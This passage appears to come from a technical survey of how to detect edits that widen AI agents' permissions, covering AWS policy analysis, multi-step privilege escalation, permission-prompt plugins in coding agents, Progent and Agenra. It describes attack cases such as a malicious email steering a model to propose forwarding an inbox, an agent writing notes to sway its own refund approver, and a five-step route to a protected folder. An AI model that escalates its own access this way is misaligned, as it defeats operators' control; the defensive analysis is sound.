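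Zelkova, AWS's checker for single policies, can't reproduce these decisions by examining each policy separately. In case C it reports that Photo's policy doesn't allow Ace's request, because the policy names account 111 and not Ace. So in both B and C, it finds that Ace's policy allows the request and Photo's doesn't. But AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C, so no rule for combining the two answers can be right in both cases. Requiring both policies to allow the request misses real access in C, and requiring only one reports nonexistent access in B.

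The model, called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, fixes this by evaluating Photo's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account. If no deny rule matches, it allows the request when

$$I(\text{Ace}) \land \big(R(\text{Ace}) \lor R(111)\big),$$

where $I(\text{Ace})$ means that Ace's identity policy allows the request and $R(x)$ means that Photo's policy would allow it from $x$. $R(111)$ is true in case C but not in case B.

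Checking each policy separately can also miss a widening caused by a deleted deny rule, because a deny in one policy overrides an allow in another. Suppose the support agent's identity policy has a single rule, which denies exports from the payroll folder, and the folder's own policy lets the agent read everything in it. Within one account, AWS needs an allow from only one of the two policies. If somebody deletes the deny rule, the agent can export the payroll files, but a comparison of the identity policy's two versions finds no new access because that policy still permits nothing.

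Barnett and colleagues tested their model against the Java code that decides real requests and against a Scala program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. About 1,500 tests covered the possible combinations of policy types, with each policy allowing the request, explicitly denying it or not allowing it. The model agreed with the Java code in every test. The Scala program got two unusual cases wrong, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One case combined a deny rule that exempts certain users with a separate cap on what a user may do. A customer who built a checker from the documentation would probably have made the same mistakes.

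The tests don't vary the wording of each policy, because Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova for that. The tests are good evidence about how AWS combines policies, but they aren't a proof.

One team at Amazon already uses the model to check edits to service control policies, which set the maximum permissions for whole accounts. Before the team changes a policy, its tool checks that the new version doesn't allow access that should never be possible and that applications keep the permissions they need. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since the model processed 99% of a million randomly chosen requests within 349 milliseconds. In 2025 the model was an internal service, and AWS was still building versions for customers.

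### Permissions that lead to more permissions

A correct model of all the current policies still misses what an agent could do after changing them. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with a role called `dept2/Admin`. It may create and edit roles whose names start with `dept2/`, except for itself. A storage folder called `classified` can be read only by roles whose names start with `dept1/`. Whoever controls `dept2/Admin` can still read it in five steps:

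1. Create a new role whose name starts with `dept2/`.
2. Give that role permission to change the policies on storage folders.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the policy that protects `classified`.
5. Read the files.

The original policies permit the first three steps, and none of those touches the folder. To catch such chains, a checker has to compare what the agent could eventually do. Let $q$ be the current state of all policies, roles and credentials, and let $R(q)$ be every call the agent could make, now or after using its permissions to gain others. An edit that changes $q$ to $q'$ widens the agent's effective authority if

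$$R(q') \not\subseteq R(q).$$

Granting somebody the right to edit `dept2/` roles adds only role-related calls to the permit set, but it adds reading `classified` to $R(q)$.

Shevrin and Margalit search for these chains with bounded model checking. They describe the accounts and the attacker's credentials with true-or-false variables, and write a rule for how each relevant AWS action changes them. A solver looks for a one-step route to a chosen target, then a two-step route, and so on. To keep the search manageable, they treat each policy as original, updated or deleted, and assume that an updated policy permits whatever the attacker wants. They also set a fixed limit on how many roles and other things the attacker can create. The search runs on a file that describes the accounts, so a team can test an edit without applying it.

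A security team at a large financial institution used the tool on about 100 accounts that weren't yet in production. The team ran 141 searches, and 99 found at least one route. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those were access the role was supposed to have. Only two routes had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing, and changing one policy was usually enough to close most of the routes to a target. In one case, somebody had apparently copied a policy from another account and left the old account number in a deny rule, so the rule blocked nothing.

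The other 42 searches found no route within ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit report that those targets were unreachable, but the search doesn't prove it. Their model can miss attacks because it covers only some AWS actions, and it can report impossible ones because it ignores network restrictions.

A hand-picked list of actions may leave out a lot. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and grouped the ones that can spread permissions into 219 templates. Each template gives the type of thing that has the permissions, the type that gains them and the operations that connect them.

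| How permissions spread | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| A direct request to AWS | Attach a policy to oneself | 15 |
| A request through another service | Update a deployment so that a function runs under a different role | 149 |
| Inheritance | Add a user to a group | 6 |
| Running code under another identity | Replace a function's code | 42 |
| Taking over credentials | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

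According to Hu and colleagues, Shevrin and Margalit's method doesn't cover requests through another service at all, and none of the four earlier detectors they examined fully covers any of the five categories. The counts don't show how often each route occurs in practice, so although 149 of the 219 templates use that route, two-thirds of real attacks may not.

Their own detector recalculates who holds which permissions until no more permissions spread. It then lets the attacker use one of those permissions and repeats the calculation. They illustrate it with the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of over 100 million customers. In their version, the attacker controls a server whose role can take on a second role that can read the stored files.

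The support agent could gain access to payroll files in much the same way. Suppose an edit lets it update the code of a function that formats receipts, and the function runs under a role that can read the payroll folder. The agent can now rewrite the function to copy the payroll files. A reviewer who sees only a new permission to edit receipt code has little reason to check access to payroll.

### The limits of any general checker

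Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no checker can find every such chain in every system. They represent permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A command checks that certain rights are present before it changes the table, which it can do by adding or removing rights and by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it.

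Harrison and colleagues call a starting table safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacks it. Their proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square.
- A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square. One further right shows where the machine is and what state it is in.
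- Each command imitates one move of the machine. When the machine goes past the last square, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents a Turing machine's final state appears in the permission table only if the machine reaches that state. No program can predict this for every Turing machine, so no program can decide for every permission table whether it is safe.

This argument depends on the ability to create new subjects or objects. Without it, the number of possible tables is finite and a search must eventually end. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, like the comparison of policies with wildcards. It is also decidable if every command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems aren't very realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

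Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper, neither of which affects the main result. One was the assumption, in the proof about commands that make a single change, that deleting rights never matters. They repaired that proof. The other concerned questions about a particular object. They showed that the problem remains undecidable even for a named subject, object and right, which is the version an operator would care about. No general method can therefore determine whether a particular agent could ever read a particular folder.

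The result does not rule out checking particular systems. Shevrin and Margalit's search always ends because they limit both the number of steps and the number of new resources, but it can miss an attack that needs even one step or one role more than the limit. An operator can also avoid much of the problem by giving the agent no way to change permissions, directly or through another service.

### When a credential is broader than the policy

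Restrictions can also disappear when a system issues a credential to put an approved policy into effect. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the content or recipient. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine, and nothing in the credential would make it reject a different document addressed to Bob.

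Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

$$\alpha\big(\mathcal{E}(M(P))\big) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is everything they let the agent do. The function $\alpha$ describes those effects in the policy's terms, such as "this summary goes to Alice". The set $[\![P]\!]$ contains the effects that the policy permits. Delivery to Bob is outside this set, so the credential is too broad.

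Comparing two versions of $P$ can't reveal this problem, because a change to how the system issues credentials leaves $P$ unchanged. A program can check the condition under three demanding assumptions: the policy and the tools' effects are described in a sufficiently simple logic, the translation never understates what a call affects, and no route bypasses the checks. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose "effect contracts", which list what each tool operation may read, send and change. An incomplete contract would give false reassurance, so somebody has to update it if a tool starts forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same.

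The support agent's refund rule sets a limit of 50, but the payment company's key may well work for refunds of any size. This does little harm while the enforcement point keeps the key and checks every call. But if somebody copies the key to a folder that the agent can export, and the agent has another way to contact the payment company, the limit no longer holds, even though neither the policy nor the key has changed.

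### Permissions spread over several agents

Splitting a task among agents can multiply a limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item hands the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A single agent can cause the same result if it retries a purchase after a timeout, since the original order may have gone through.

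The usual remedy is a shared record of the remaining allowance. An agent checks the record and reserves the item in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both reserve the last one. Each purchase also keeps the same identifier when the agent retries, so the shop can recognise duplicates. Zhou and Zhang point out that this works less well with language-model agents than with ordinary programs. After a timeout, an agent may change its plan, split the order or use a different shop, and the new attempt then lacks the original identifier.

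Agents can also gain authority by influencing each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to screen for this before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, provided the connection is important enough. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

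The screening is most useful for approvals. Suppose a second agent approves large refunds after reading the notes on a ticket, and an edit lets the support agent write those notes. The support agent's refund permissions have not changed, but it can now influence the decision about its own request. Parisel calls this decision manipulation and treats it as a reason for review. The method also flags an agent that can both approve another agent's access and influence what that agent does.

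Parisel presents this as a cautious model of what could happen. An arrow doesn't prove that one agent can make another act, so some warnings will be false alarms. The method can also miss a real problem, because it scores a link's importance by how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure, with extra weight for sensitive resources. In the worked example, a link between finance and engineering scores about 0.219, which just meets the chosen threshold. A link within one part of finance scores 0.014, and the method leaves it out even though it carries approval decisions. If a support agent and its refund approver work entirely within the same department, the screening could miss their connection for the same reason. An operator would do better to examine every link to an approver, whatever its score.

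### Usage limits and the order of calls

Usage limits make even a single agent's policy harder to compare, because each call can affect which later calls the policy allows. *Agenra*, the policy language from Shivakumar and colleagues, addresses this by comparing whole sequences of calls. Each permission has a quota. When the agent makes a call, the enforcement program checks the permissions in order and deducts from the quota of the first one that matches and has quota left.

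In the main example, an agent should delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy lists one deletion of B, followed by one deletion of A, but the agent can delete them in either order. The program refuses a second deletion of A because the agent has already used the one allowed.

Now somebody widens the B permission so that it covers either object. If the agent deletes A first, the program charges the widened permission, since it comes first in the list and now matches. The remaining permission covers only A, so the program refuses the deletion of B and the legitimate task fails. If the agent instead tries to delete A twice, the program charges the widened permission for one deletion and the original A permission for the other. Both deletions go through, which the task was never supposed to allow. (This could matter if, say, another program recreates A in between.)

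Ordinary checks miss both problems. Each version allows a single deletion of A and a single deletion of B, so a comparison of individual calls finds no difference. A test that deletes B and then A also succeeds under both versions.

A better rule for choosing which permission each deletion uses up would help only partly. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and each works once. If the agent deletes A first, using up the first permission prevents it from deleting B next, and using up the second prevents it from deleting C. The next deletion isn't known in advance, so no fixed rule always chooses correctly. In the original example, a better choice would let the legitimate task finish, but the agent could still delete A twice unless the policy also had a limit for each object.

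Shivakumar and colleagues separate two properties that an edit should have. Let $\text{Adm}(P)$ be all the sequences of calls that a policy $P$ admits from the start of a task, given the same results from outside services. An edit from $P$ to $P'$ preserves existing workflows if

$$\text{Adm}(P) \subseteq \text{Adm}(P').$$

The new policy is safe if $\text{Adm}(P')$ contains no forbidden sequence. Checking this requires somebody to specify which sequences are forbidden. Four edits to the deletion policy show that neither property implies the other.

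| Edit | Do all the existing workflows still work? | Does the new policy admit a forbidden sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the B permission to cover A | No | Yes |
| Add another permission to delete A | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the permission to delete A | No | No |
| Swap the order of the two permissions | Yes | No |

*Agenra* can certify that an edit preserves workflows. A general proof covers simple edits, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end or reordering permissions that never match the same call. For other edits, a Python program proposes a way to match the old quota counters with the new ones. The proof language Lean then checks that every charge possible under the old policy has a counterpart under the new one. Checking a revision takes about a tenth of a second. If the check fails, the edit may still be harmless.

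This certificate doesn't protect against widening. For sequences, an edit is a widening if $\text{Adm}(P') \not\subseteq \text{Adm}(P)$, but the certificate checks the opposite direction. Raising a quota therefore always passes the preservation check, even when the increase lets an agent send the same report twice. An operator needs a separate search for forbidden sequences. *Agenra* provides one, but it covers only a chosen number of steps and the service results that the operator lists, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of steps.

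Shivakumar and colleagues tested the preservation check on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. A separate program tried every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all the workflows. *Agenra* certified all 21 and none of the other 30. Of the 21, 16 needed only the general proof. Replaying the calls confirmed every lost workflow. This is a good result for the method, but 24 of the 51 revisions are the possible orderings of one policy with four permissions, and Shivakumar and colleagues say the collection isn't a representative sample of real maintenance.

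They also altered policies in 67 systematic ways to see what would go wrong. Five alterations let the agent do too much, 22 stopped useful work, and two did both. The rest either didn't change the verdicts or produced invalid policies. If real mistakes are similar, users will report far more of them than they miss, because people tend to report broken tasks. The five alterations that only added authority would not have led to such reports.

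The only real edit in the evaluation came from the app builder Dyad, which raised its free-message quota from five to ten. *Agenra* certified that everything possible under the old quota remained possible, but it used a simplified model of Dyad. The real application gives quota back when a message fails and resets it after a while, and the model does neither.

The proofs also assume that each of the agent's calls finishes before the next begins. *Agenra* enforces this with a lock that works only within one running copy, so two purchasing agents with separate copies would need another way to share a limit. The proofs further assume that outside services return the same results under the old and new policies, which could fail if, for example, a directory changes between two lookups.

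Lean checks the calls, but Python translates the policy into Lean's terms and then runs the tool. Shivakumar and colleagues haven't proved the Python part correct, so a bug there could make the tool run with arguments that Lean hadn't approved. The tools' declarations also have to be right. In one experiment, a bulk-deletion tool declared fewer deletions than it carried out, and *Agenra* let the undeclared deletion through.

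## Which edits can safely be accepted from whom

Comparing two versions of a policy shows what an edit would permit, but whether to accept the edit also depends on who proposed it. For example, a support manager can raise an agent's refund limit to 500, but a fraud-screening service connected to the agent shouldn't be able to, even if the company trusts it to approve or refuse individual refunds. Raising the limit changes the rules under which those individual decisions are made.

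### Older systems that keep the two rights apart

In System R, an IBM research database from the 1970s, whoever creates a table has every right over it and can grant some of those rights to other users. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a "grant option" that the owner can include or leave out when granting a right. A user who is given read access without it can read the table but can't let anyone else read it.

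Users of System R can revoke only the grants they made, so the database has to store who made each grant. If two people independently gave someone the same right, that person keeps it when only one of them revokes it. The database treats a revoked grant as if it had never been made, so people who were passed the right can lose it too. Suppose that B gives X the right to delete rows at time 20, X passes it to Y at time 25, and C also gives it to X at time 30. If B then revokes the grant, X keeps the right because of C's grant, but Y loses it because, without B's grant, X had no right to pass on at time 25.

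Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial security separates the right to certify a procedure from the right to execute it. In a company that follows the model, the clerk who runs the payment procedure can't also certify that it handles payments correctly.

Kubernetes normally stops people from creating roles with more rights than they hold. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* adds that they must hold those rights over at least the same part of the cluster. A new cluster starts with a super-user credential because somebody has to create the first roles without already holding their permissions. The rule stops administrators from gaining rights by writing roles for themselves, but an administrator with broad rights can still give an agent far too many of them by mistake, because the rule compares the new role with the editor's permissions, not with the role's previous version.

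SELinux, a Linux security system that blocks any access its policy doesn't allow, also has a rule type that limits what policy authors can write. A `neverallow` statement makes the compiler stop if any allow rule grants the forbidden access. It works like the fixed reference policy in the earlier comparison of AWS policies, but only if the check runs. *"neverallow" rules seem to not be taken into account* (Métrich, 2023) describes adding such a statement in a module to prevent anyone from freezing a security program. The module loaded without an error, but the program could still be frozen. A maintainer replied that SELinux checks these statements only while building the policy, and for modules only if a configuration file turns the check on.

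### What a checker can accept without knowing who wrote the rules

Coding agents now let security plugins, team approval services, phone apps and other parties answer permission prompts on the operator's behalf. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that a party trusted only to answer prompts could also change the rules for later calls in a widely used coding agent. They then worked out which edits a system could safely accept from such a party.

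Let $D(P)$ be the denied set of policy $P$, and let $P_0$ be the policy that the operator wrote. Everything in $D(P_0)$ should stay denied, however many edits other parties make. If a system doesn't record who wrote each rule, it can guarantee this only by accepting an edit from $P$ to $P'$ when

$$D(P) \subseteq D(P').$$

This condition is sufficient. If each accepted edit preserves every existing denial, the denied set never loses an element, so it always contains $D(P_0)$.

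Fei and colleagues prove that no safe checker given only the policy file and the proposed edit can accept more edits than the condition allows. Suppose the fraud service blocks refunds on order 8812 while it investigates, then asks to remove its own block. The policy file contains the rule but not its author, so another company could have exactly the same file because its operator blocked the order during a lawsuit. The checker must give both companies the same answer, and if it accepts the edit, it cancels a restriction that the second operator chose.

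When a policy either permits or refuses every call, this condition is equivalent to the earlier test for widening, because everything denied stays denied exactly when nothing new is permitted. The two can differ when a policy can also ask the operator for approval. The fraud service can already approve a call that needs approval, so Fei and colleagues don't count such calls as denied. An edit could therefore meet their condition and still let those calls go through later without asking the operator. An operator who wants to catch every widening needs their stricter version, in which no call may move from "refuse" to "ask" or from "ask" to "allow".

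### Why deletions and additions can both be grants

Removing a deny rule grants whatever the rule was blocking, unless another rule still blocks it. Replacing a list of deny rules does the same for every old rule the new list leaves out, even if the new list is longer. A checker that classifies edits by type could easily treat the replacement as a restriction, because the edit mentions only deny rules.

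SELinux has had this problem since it added deny rules. Red Hat's *How SELinux deny rules improve system security* (2025) explains that before version 3.6 of SELinux's user tools, removing access meant rewriting the part of the policy that allowed it. A deny rule can now remove the access while leaving that part unchanged. In one example, an administrator adds a module that stops restricted users from running `ssh`, a program for connecting to other computers. If somebody later uninstalls the module during a cleanup, those users can run `ssh` again. A `neverallow` statement forbidding that access could catch this because SELinux applies deny rules before it checks `neverallow`. The policy passes while the deny rule is present, but once somebody deletes it, the old allow rule violates the statement and the build stops, provided the check is on.

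Adding an allow rule can be a grant for two reasons. First, the support agent's policy refuses any call that no rule mentions, so an allow rule for a new tool permits something new. The second reason applies to the many coding agents that instead ask a person about unmentioned calls. For them, a new allow rule doesn't permit anything that the permission check refused, because deny rules still override it, but other programs may also use the rules.

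Some agents run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and websites a program can reach. Suppose the sandbox builds its list of reachable websites from the allow rules for a tool that reads web pages, and somebody adds a rule that lets the tool read a partner's site. The permission check still refuses the same tool calls as before, but any command in the sandbox can now connect to the partner's site and send data there.

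Fei and colleagues therefore define the denied set to include everything that any check refuses, with a separate entry for each check. They tested several ways of accepting edits on 20,000 random sequences in a model of one agent's settings. Refusing only edits that weakened deny rules protected the permission check, but more than a third of the sequences still lost a sandbox restriction. No sequence lost a restriction under the filters that covered every check.

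### When the remaining rules cover a deleted one

Some deletions are harmless. If a policy blocks exports of both `payroll*` and `payroll-2026*`, deleting the second rule changes nothing because the first still blocks those exports. To accept such a deletion, a checker has to read the current rules and prove that the remaining ones block everything the deleted one did.

If patterns use only one kind of wildcard, it is easy to check whether a remaining rule covers everything a deleted one did. The checker replaces each star in the deleted pattern with a character that appears in no rule, such as `#`, and tests whether any remaining rule matches the result. If somebody deletes `payroll-2026*` and `payroll*` remains, the deletion is safe because `payroll*` matches `payroll-2026#`. If somebody deletes `payroll*` and only `payroll-2026*` remains, the checker refuses the edit because `payroll-2026*`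 doesn't match `payroll#`. One test string is enough because only a wildcard can match `#`, so a rule that matches it would also match any other text in that position.

With two kinds of wildcard, several rules may together cover a deleted rule that none of them covers alone. Suppose `?` stands for exactly one character, the deleted rule blocked `payroll*`, and the remaining rules block `payroll` and `payroll?*`. The first remaining rule covers the exact name and the second covers every longer name that starts with it, so both are needed to cover everything the deleted rule blocked.

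Fei and colleagues prove that the general problem is then coNP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Solvers often handle such problems well in practice, as the AWS tools do for policy comparisons. A simpler option is to accept a deletion only if a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. This sometimes rejects a harmless edit, such as the one with `payroll?*`, but it never accepts a dangerous one.

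### What authorship records add

If the policy records who wrote each rule, the fraud service can remove its own block on order 8812 without being able to remove the operator's blocks. The checker looks separately at the rules of each author $c$ other than the party proposing the edit. Writing $P_c$ for the rules that $c$ wrote, it requires

$$D(P_c) \subseteq D(P'_c).$$

Every other author's restrictions then survive, and the party can still lift any restriction that only its own rules impose. If the party removes a rule that denies a call, the call stays denied if somebody else's rule also denies it, just as a System R user keeps a right after one grant is revoked if somebody else also granted it.

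Fei and colleagues show that two edits can defeat a check that accepts an edit if every call it newly permits was denied only by the editing party's own rules. Suppose the service has added a copy of the operator's payroll rule. It first deletes the operator's original, which permits nothing new because the copy still blocks the folders. It then deletes the copy, which is now the only rule blocking them. Both deletions pass the check, but the operator's restriction is gone. Comparing each party's rules separately catches the first deletion.

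An even simpler check looks only at the labels and lets a party delete or replace only the rules it wrote, but it refuses some harmless edits. In Fei and colleagues' tests, it was about a hundred times as fast as comparing each author's rules, but every method they tried took at most 1.2 milliseconds, so the difference hardly matters. The table shows how the three methods treat edits that the fraud service might propose.

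| Proposed edit | Compare the whole denied set | Compare each author's rules | Check labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a block on order 8812 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Remove its own block on order 8812 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Remove the operator's `payroll*` block | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Remove the operator's `payroll-2026*` block while the operator's `payroll*` block remains | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

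The labels have to be specific enough to tell one plugin from another. If they distinguish only the operator from everybody else, the operator's rules are safe, but one plugin can remove the blocks that another added. The labels also have to be stored where the labelled parties can't edit them.

Recording who wrote each allow rule doesn't help when a sandbox uses those rules as its list of reachable websites, because commands can connect to a site as soon as any author adds it. The system has to either refuse such additions from parties without administrative rights or build the sandbox's list from rules those parties can't change.

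Authorship records also let an operator uninstall a plugin cleanly. Without them, deleting the plugin's allow rules may also delete identical rules that the operator wrote, and leaving the plugin's rules in place may keep permissions that nobody needs any more. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, labels each rule that an extension adds and removes exactly those rules when the extension stops. It also drops any allow rules that an extension tries to add, so extensions can only tighten the policy.

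### When it is safe to save an "always allow" answer

An "always allow" answer often saves a rule that covers more than the call the person was asked about, as in the earlier `npm test` example. Suppose a version of the support agent asks before each export. It asks to export `reports`, the person chooses "always allow", and the program saves a rule that allows all exports.

With deny-overrides, the block on `payroll` still holds. But in some systems the last matching rule decides, and the saved rule comes after the operator's, so the answer about `reports` also allows access to `payroll`. The same thing happens in systems that give each rule a priority if the saved rule has a higher priority than the block.

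Fei and colleagues prove that saving answers is safe for every set of operator's deny rules only if the system does at least one of two things:

- It saves a rule for exactly the call that it asked about.
- It ranks every saved rule no higher than the lowest-ranked deny rule, with deny winning ties.

In simulations that saved rules covering every command with the same first word, about half of 5,000 runs lost one of the operator's restrictions, whether the last matching rule or rule priorities decided the outcome. No run lost a restriction under deny-overrides or when the system met either condition.

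"Safe" here means only that the permission check still denies the calls it denied before. The saved rule still widens the policy in the sense used for the support agent, because later exports no longer need approval. The rule may also loosen a sandbox that uses it, even if the rule names only one exact command. An operator should therefore review saved answers along with other policy edits.

### Predictions for thirteen designs

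Fei and colleagues used three facts to predict whether a design would preserve the operator's restrictions: what another party may change, how each check combines matching rules, and whether the system records authors. For systems that save answers, they also considered how the saved rules are ranked. Their predictions matched what they observed in all thirteen designs they examined, which came from ten agent systems. Five designs kept the restrictions and seven didn't. In the last, the permission check kept them but the sandbox didn't.

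The matches between predictions and results support the conditions well, though some count for more than others. The researchers ran nine of the designs and wrote down five of those predictions beforehand. For the other four, they compared the prediction with the source code or a model of the policy, so both the prediction and the result came from reading how the system works. The conditions are also theorems, so a wrong prediction would mostly have meant that someone had misunderstood a design or overlooked a check. The study suggests that a careful engineer can identify these details correctly. It doesn't show how common unsafe designs are, because the researchers chose systems in which another party could change something that affects later permissions.

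The four designs for saved answers show that checking the type of edit isn't enough. In all four, an answer can add only allow rules. Visual Studio Code's agent checks deny rules first, and OpenAI's Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so their permission checks still refused denied calls. The other two let a saved rule override a deny rule. The developers of one have since adopted a safe way of saving answers in their development version.

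### Progent's automatic narrowing

Progent, the research system from Shi and colleagues, applies the condition while an agent works. A language model writes a policy for the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver compares each proposal with the current policy. If the proposal permits nothing new, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, it asks for approval.

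In the earlier example of the emailed task list, the first policy that includes Slack lets the agent send messages to anyone. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a rule allowing messages only to that name. The solver confirms that this rule is narrower, so nobody has to approve it. If the malicious email causes the model to propose permission to forward the inbox, the solver detects the new permission, whatever reason the model gives for it.

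Progent also limits what the model sees when it decides whether to update the policy. The model first sees the user's request and the agent's latest tool call, but not the result of that call, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It sees the result only if it decides that an update is needed, and then writes a new policy.

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling proposals on the AgentDojo test tasks:

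| How Progent handles changes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| Keep the first policy throughout the task | 2.5% |
| Approve every widening automatically | 1.0% |
| Have a person review the first policy and every widening | 0% |

Refusing every widening of the policy led to slightly fewer successful attacks than approving every one. Even with automatic approval, only 1% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection in these tests came from starting with a narrow policy. The approval step would probably matter more against attackers who deliberately target the policy updates. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wrongly approves a widening can give the agent more authority than the task needs.

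Progent doesn't use authorship records, so it can't automatically reverse its own narrowings. If the model removes permission to read the calendar and the task later needs it, restoring that permission counts as a widening even though the original policy included it. An attacker who can't get new permissions might still persuade the model to remove useful ones, so that the task fails. A failed task is usually better than a leaked inbox, but it is still a risk of automatic narrowing.

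Organisations can also set fixed "generic" policies that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and a task's own policy can't permit a call that they forbid. If the generic policy doesn't mention a call, the task's policy decides. This is a weaker guarantee than Shi and colleagues describe when they say the agent is confined to the calls that the generic policy allows. An organisation that wants to block payroll exports in every task therefore has to forbid them explicitly, because leaving them out of the generic policy's allow rules isn't enough.

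### Changing and withdrawing permissions

Withdrawing a permission narrows the policy, so there is rarely a security reason to stop a user from doing it. Yet when Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems between April and early June 2026, they found only six that clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two of those allowed changes only between sessions, which doesn't help someone who notices a mistake during a long task. Two other systems learned new policies from a user's decisions to allow or refuse calls, but gave the user no way to prevent or undo those updates.

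The commercial agents in the review did better, but in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw folder access after granting it. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove the access only by using the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. They tested the agents in May and June 2026, and such products change quickly.

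Undoing an update can itself widen the agent's authority. Suppose a system responded to one refusal by barring the agent from ever sending email. The user has to be able to restore that permission, but a plugin shouldn't be able to do it for them. If the system recorded who made each change, it could offer the user a simple "undo" without giving other parties the same power.

### A separate path for widenings

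It makes sense to automatically accept edits that narrow an agent's permissions and to send edits that widen its permissions to someone with the authority to approve them. A system that accepted only narrowing edits would eventually stop the agent from doing new work.

For third-party plugins, a strict rule currently seems to cause very little disruption. Fei and colleagues examined 2,227 plugins from a marketplace for coding agents and found 253 that could answer permission prompts, but only two that sent policy updates. Both would still work under the check the researchers propose. The study doesn't measure how much a strict rule would disrupt employees and their agents, who may need new permissions much more often as their work changes.

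If an answer to a prompt includes a policy change that the checker refuses, Fei and colleagues recommend refusing the whole answer and showing the change to the operator. The party that answered may have approved the call only because it expected the policy change to take effect too. For example, a service might approve an export on condition that a new rule blocks all later ones. If the program ran the export without adding the rule, it would be doing something the service had not approved.

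The person who approves widenings doesn't need authority over the entire policy. In one Kubernetes example, a user can assign three named roles to other people, but only within one part of the cluster. A company could let the support manager raise refund limits to at most 500 and leave payroll exports to the security team. Shi and colleagues let users approve widenings automatically for chosen tools, such as those that only read trusted local data, and require a person's decision for the rest.

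Limiting the number of requests matters because people who see too many tend to grant too much, as Michael and Roesner note from earlier privacy research. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of updates needed approval, which seems manageable if each request shows what the agent would newly be able to do. When a payroll rule is shortened, for example, an approver can judge a request to "allow export of `payroll-2026`" but may approve "update export policy" without checking what it allows.

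## Policy-as-code review and experiments on who catches a widening

Many organisations keep their access rules in version-controlled files and review changes to them much as they review program code, a practice called policy as code. A proposed edit goes through several automatic checks, a person approves it, and the new version goes live in stages. Most of these steps are designed to catch other kinds of mistake, so a small widening of permissions can get through nearly all of them.

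### From the pull request to the policy comparison

Suppose an employee opens a pull request (a proposal to change the main copy of the files) titled "Tidy export rules". It reformats the support agent's policy and shortens the blocked pattern `payroll*` to `payroll`. A colleague opens another titled "Raise refund limit to 500". Both edits widen the agent's permissions, but only the second title makes this clear.

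The reviewer first sees a text comparison of the old and new files. The refund change is one line with two numbers in it, while the payroll change is one missing character among dozens of reformatted lines. Changes made outside the files don't appear, so when the ticket vendor adds `tickets.delete`, there is no pull request to review.

Syntax and schema checks then confirm that the file is well formed, that each rule names a real tool and that the arguments have the right types. Both edits pass, because `payroll` is a valid folder pattern and 500 is a valid amount. These checks do stop one kind of widening, in which a deny rule blocks nothing because its tool name is misspelt.

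Unit tests try sample calls and compare the results with the expected ones. A test that requires the policy to refuse a refund of 60 would fail under the new limit, so the colleague would have to change the test in the same pull request, making the widening even more visible. Any widening passes if no test tries a newly permitted call, as with the payroll edit.

The pipeline can also check the policy file against rules about what such files may contain. A common tool for this is Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates rules written in the language Rego. An operator might reject any policy that allows every tool or sets a refund limit above 300, and the second rule would stop the refund edit. A check that requires some deny rule on `files.export` to mention payroll would accept the shortened pattern. Requiring the exact pattern `payroll*` would catch the edit, but somebody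 would have had to foresee this mistake, so these checks work best for mistakes that an organisation already knows about.

A semantic comparison is the first step that reliably catches the payroll edit. It also flags the refund edit, but it misses a widening that comes from a credential, a new tool or another policy unless the operator includes those in the comparison.

### Tests generated from policy differences

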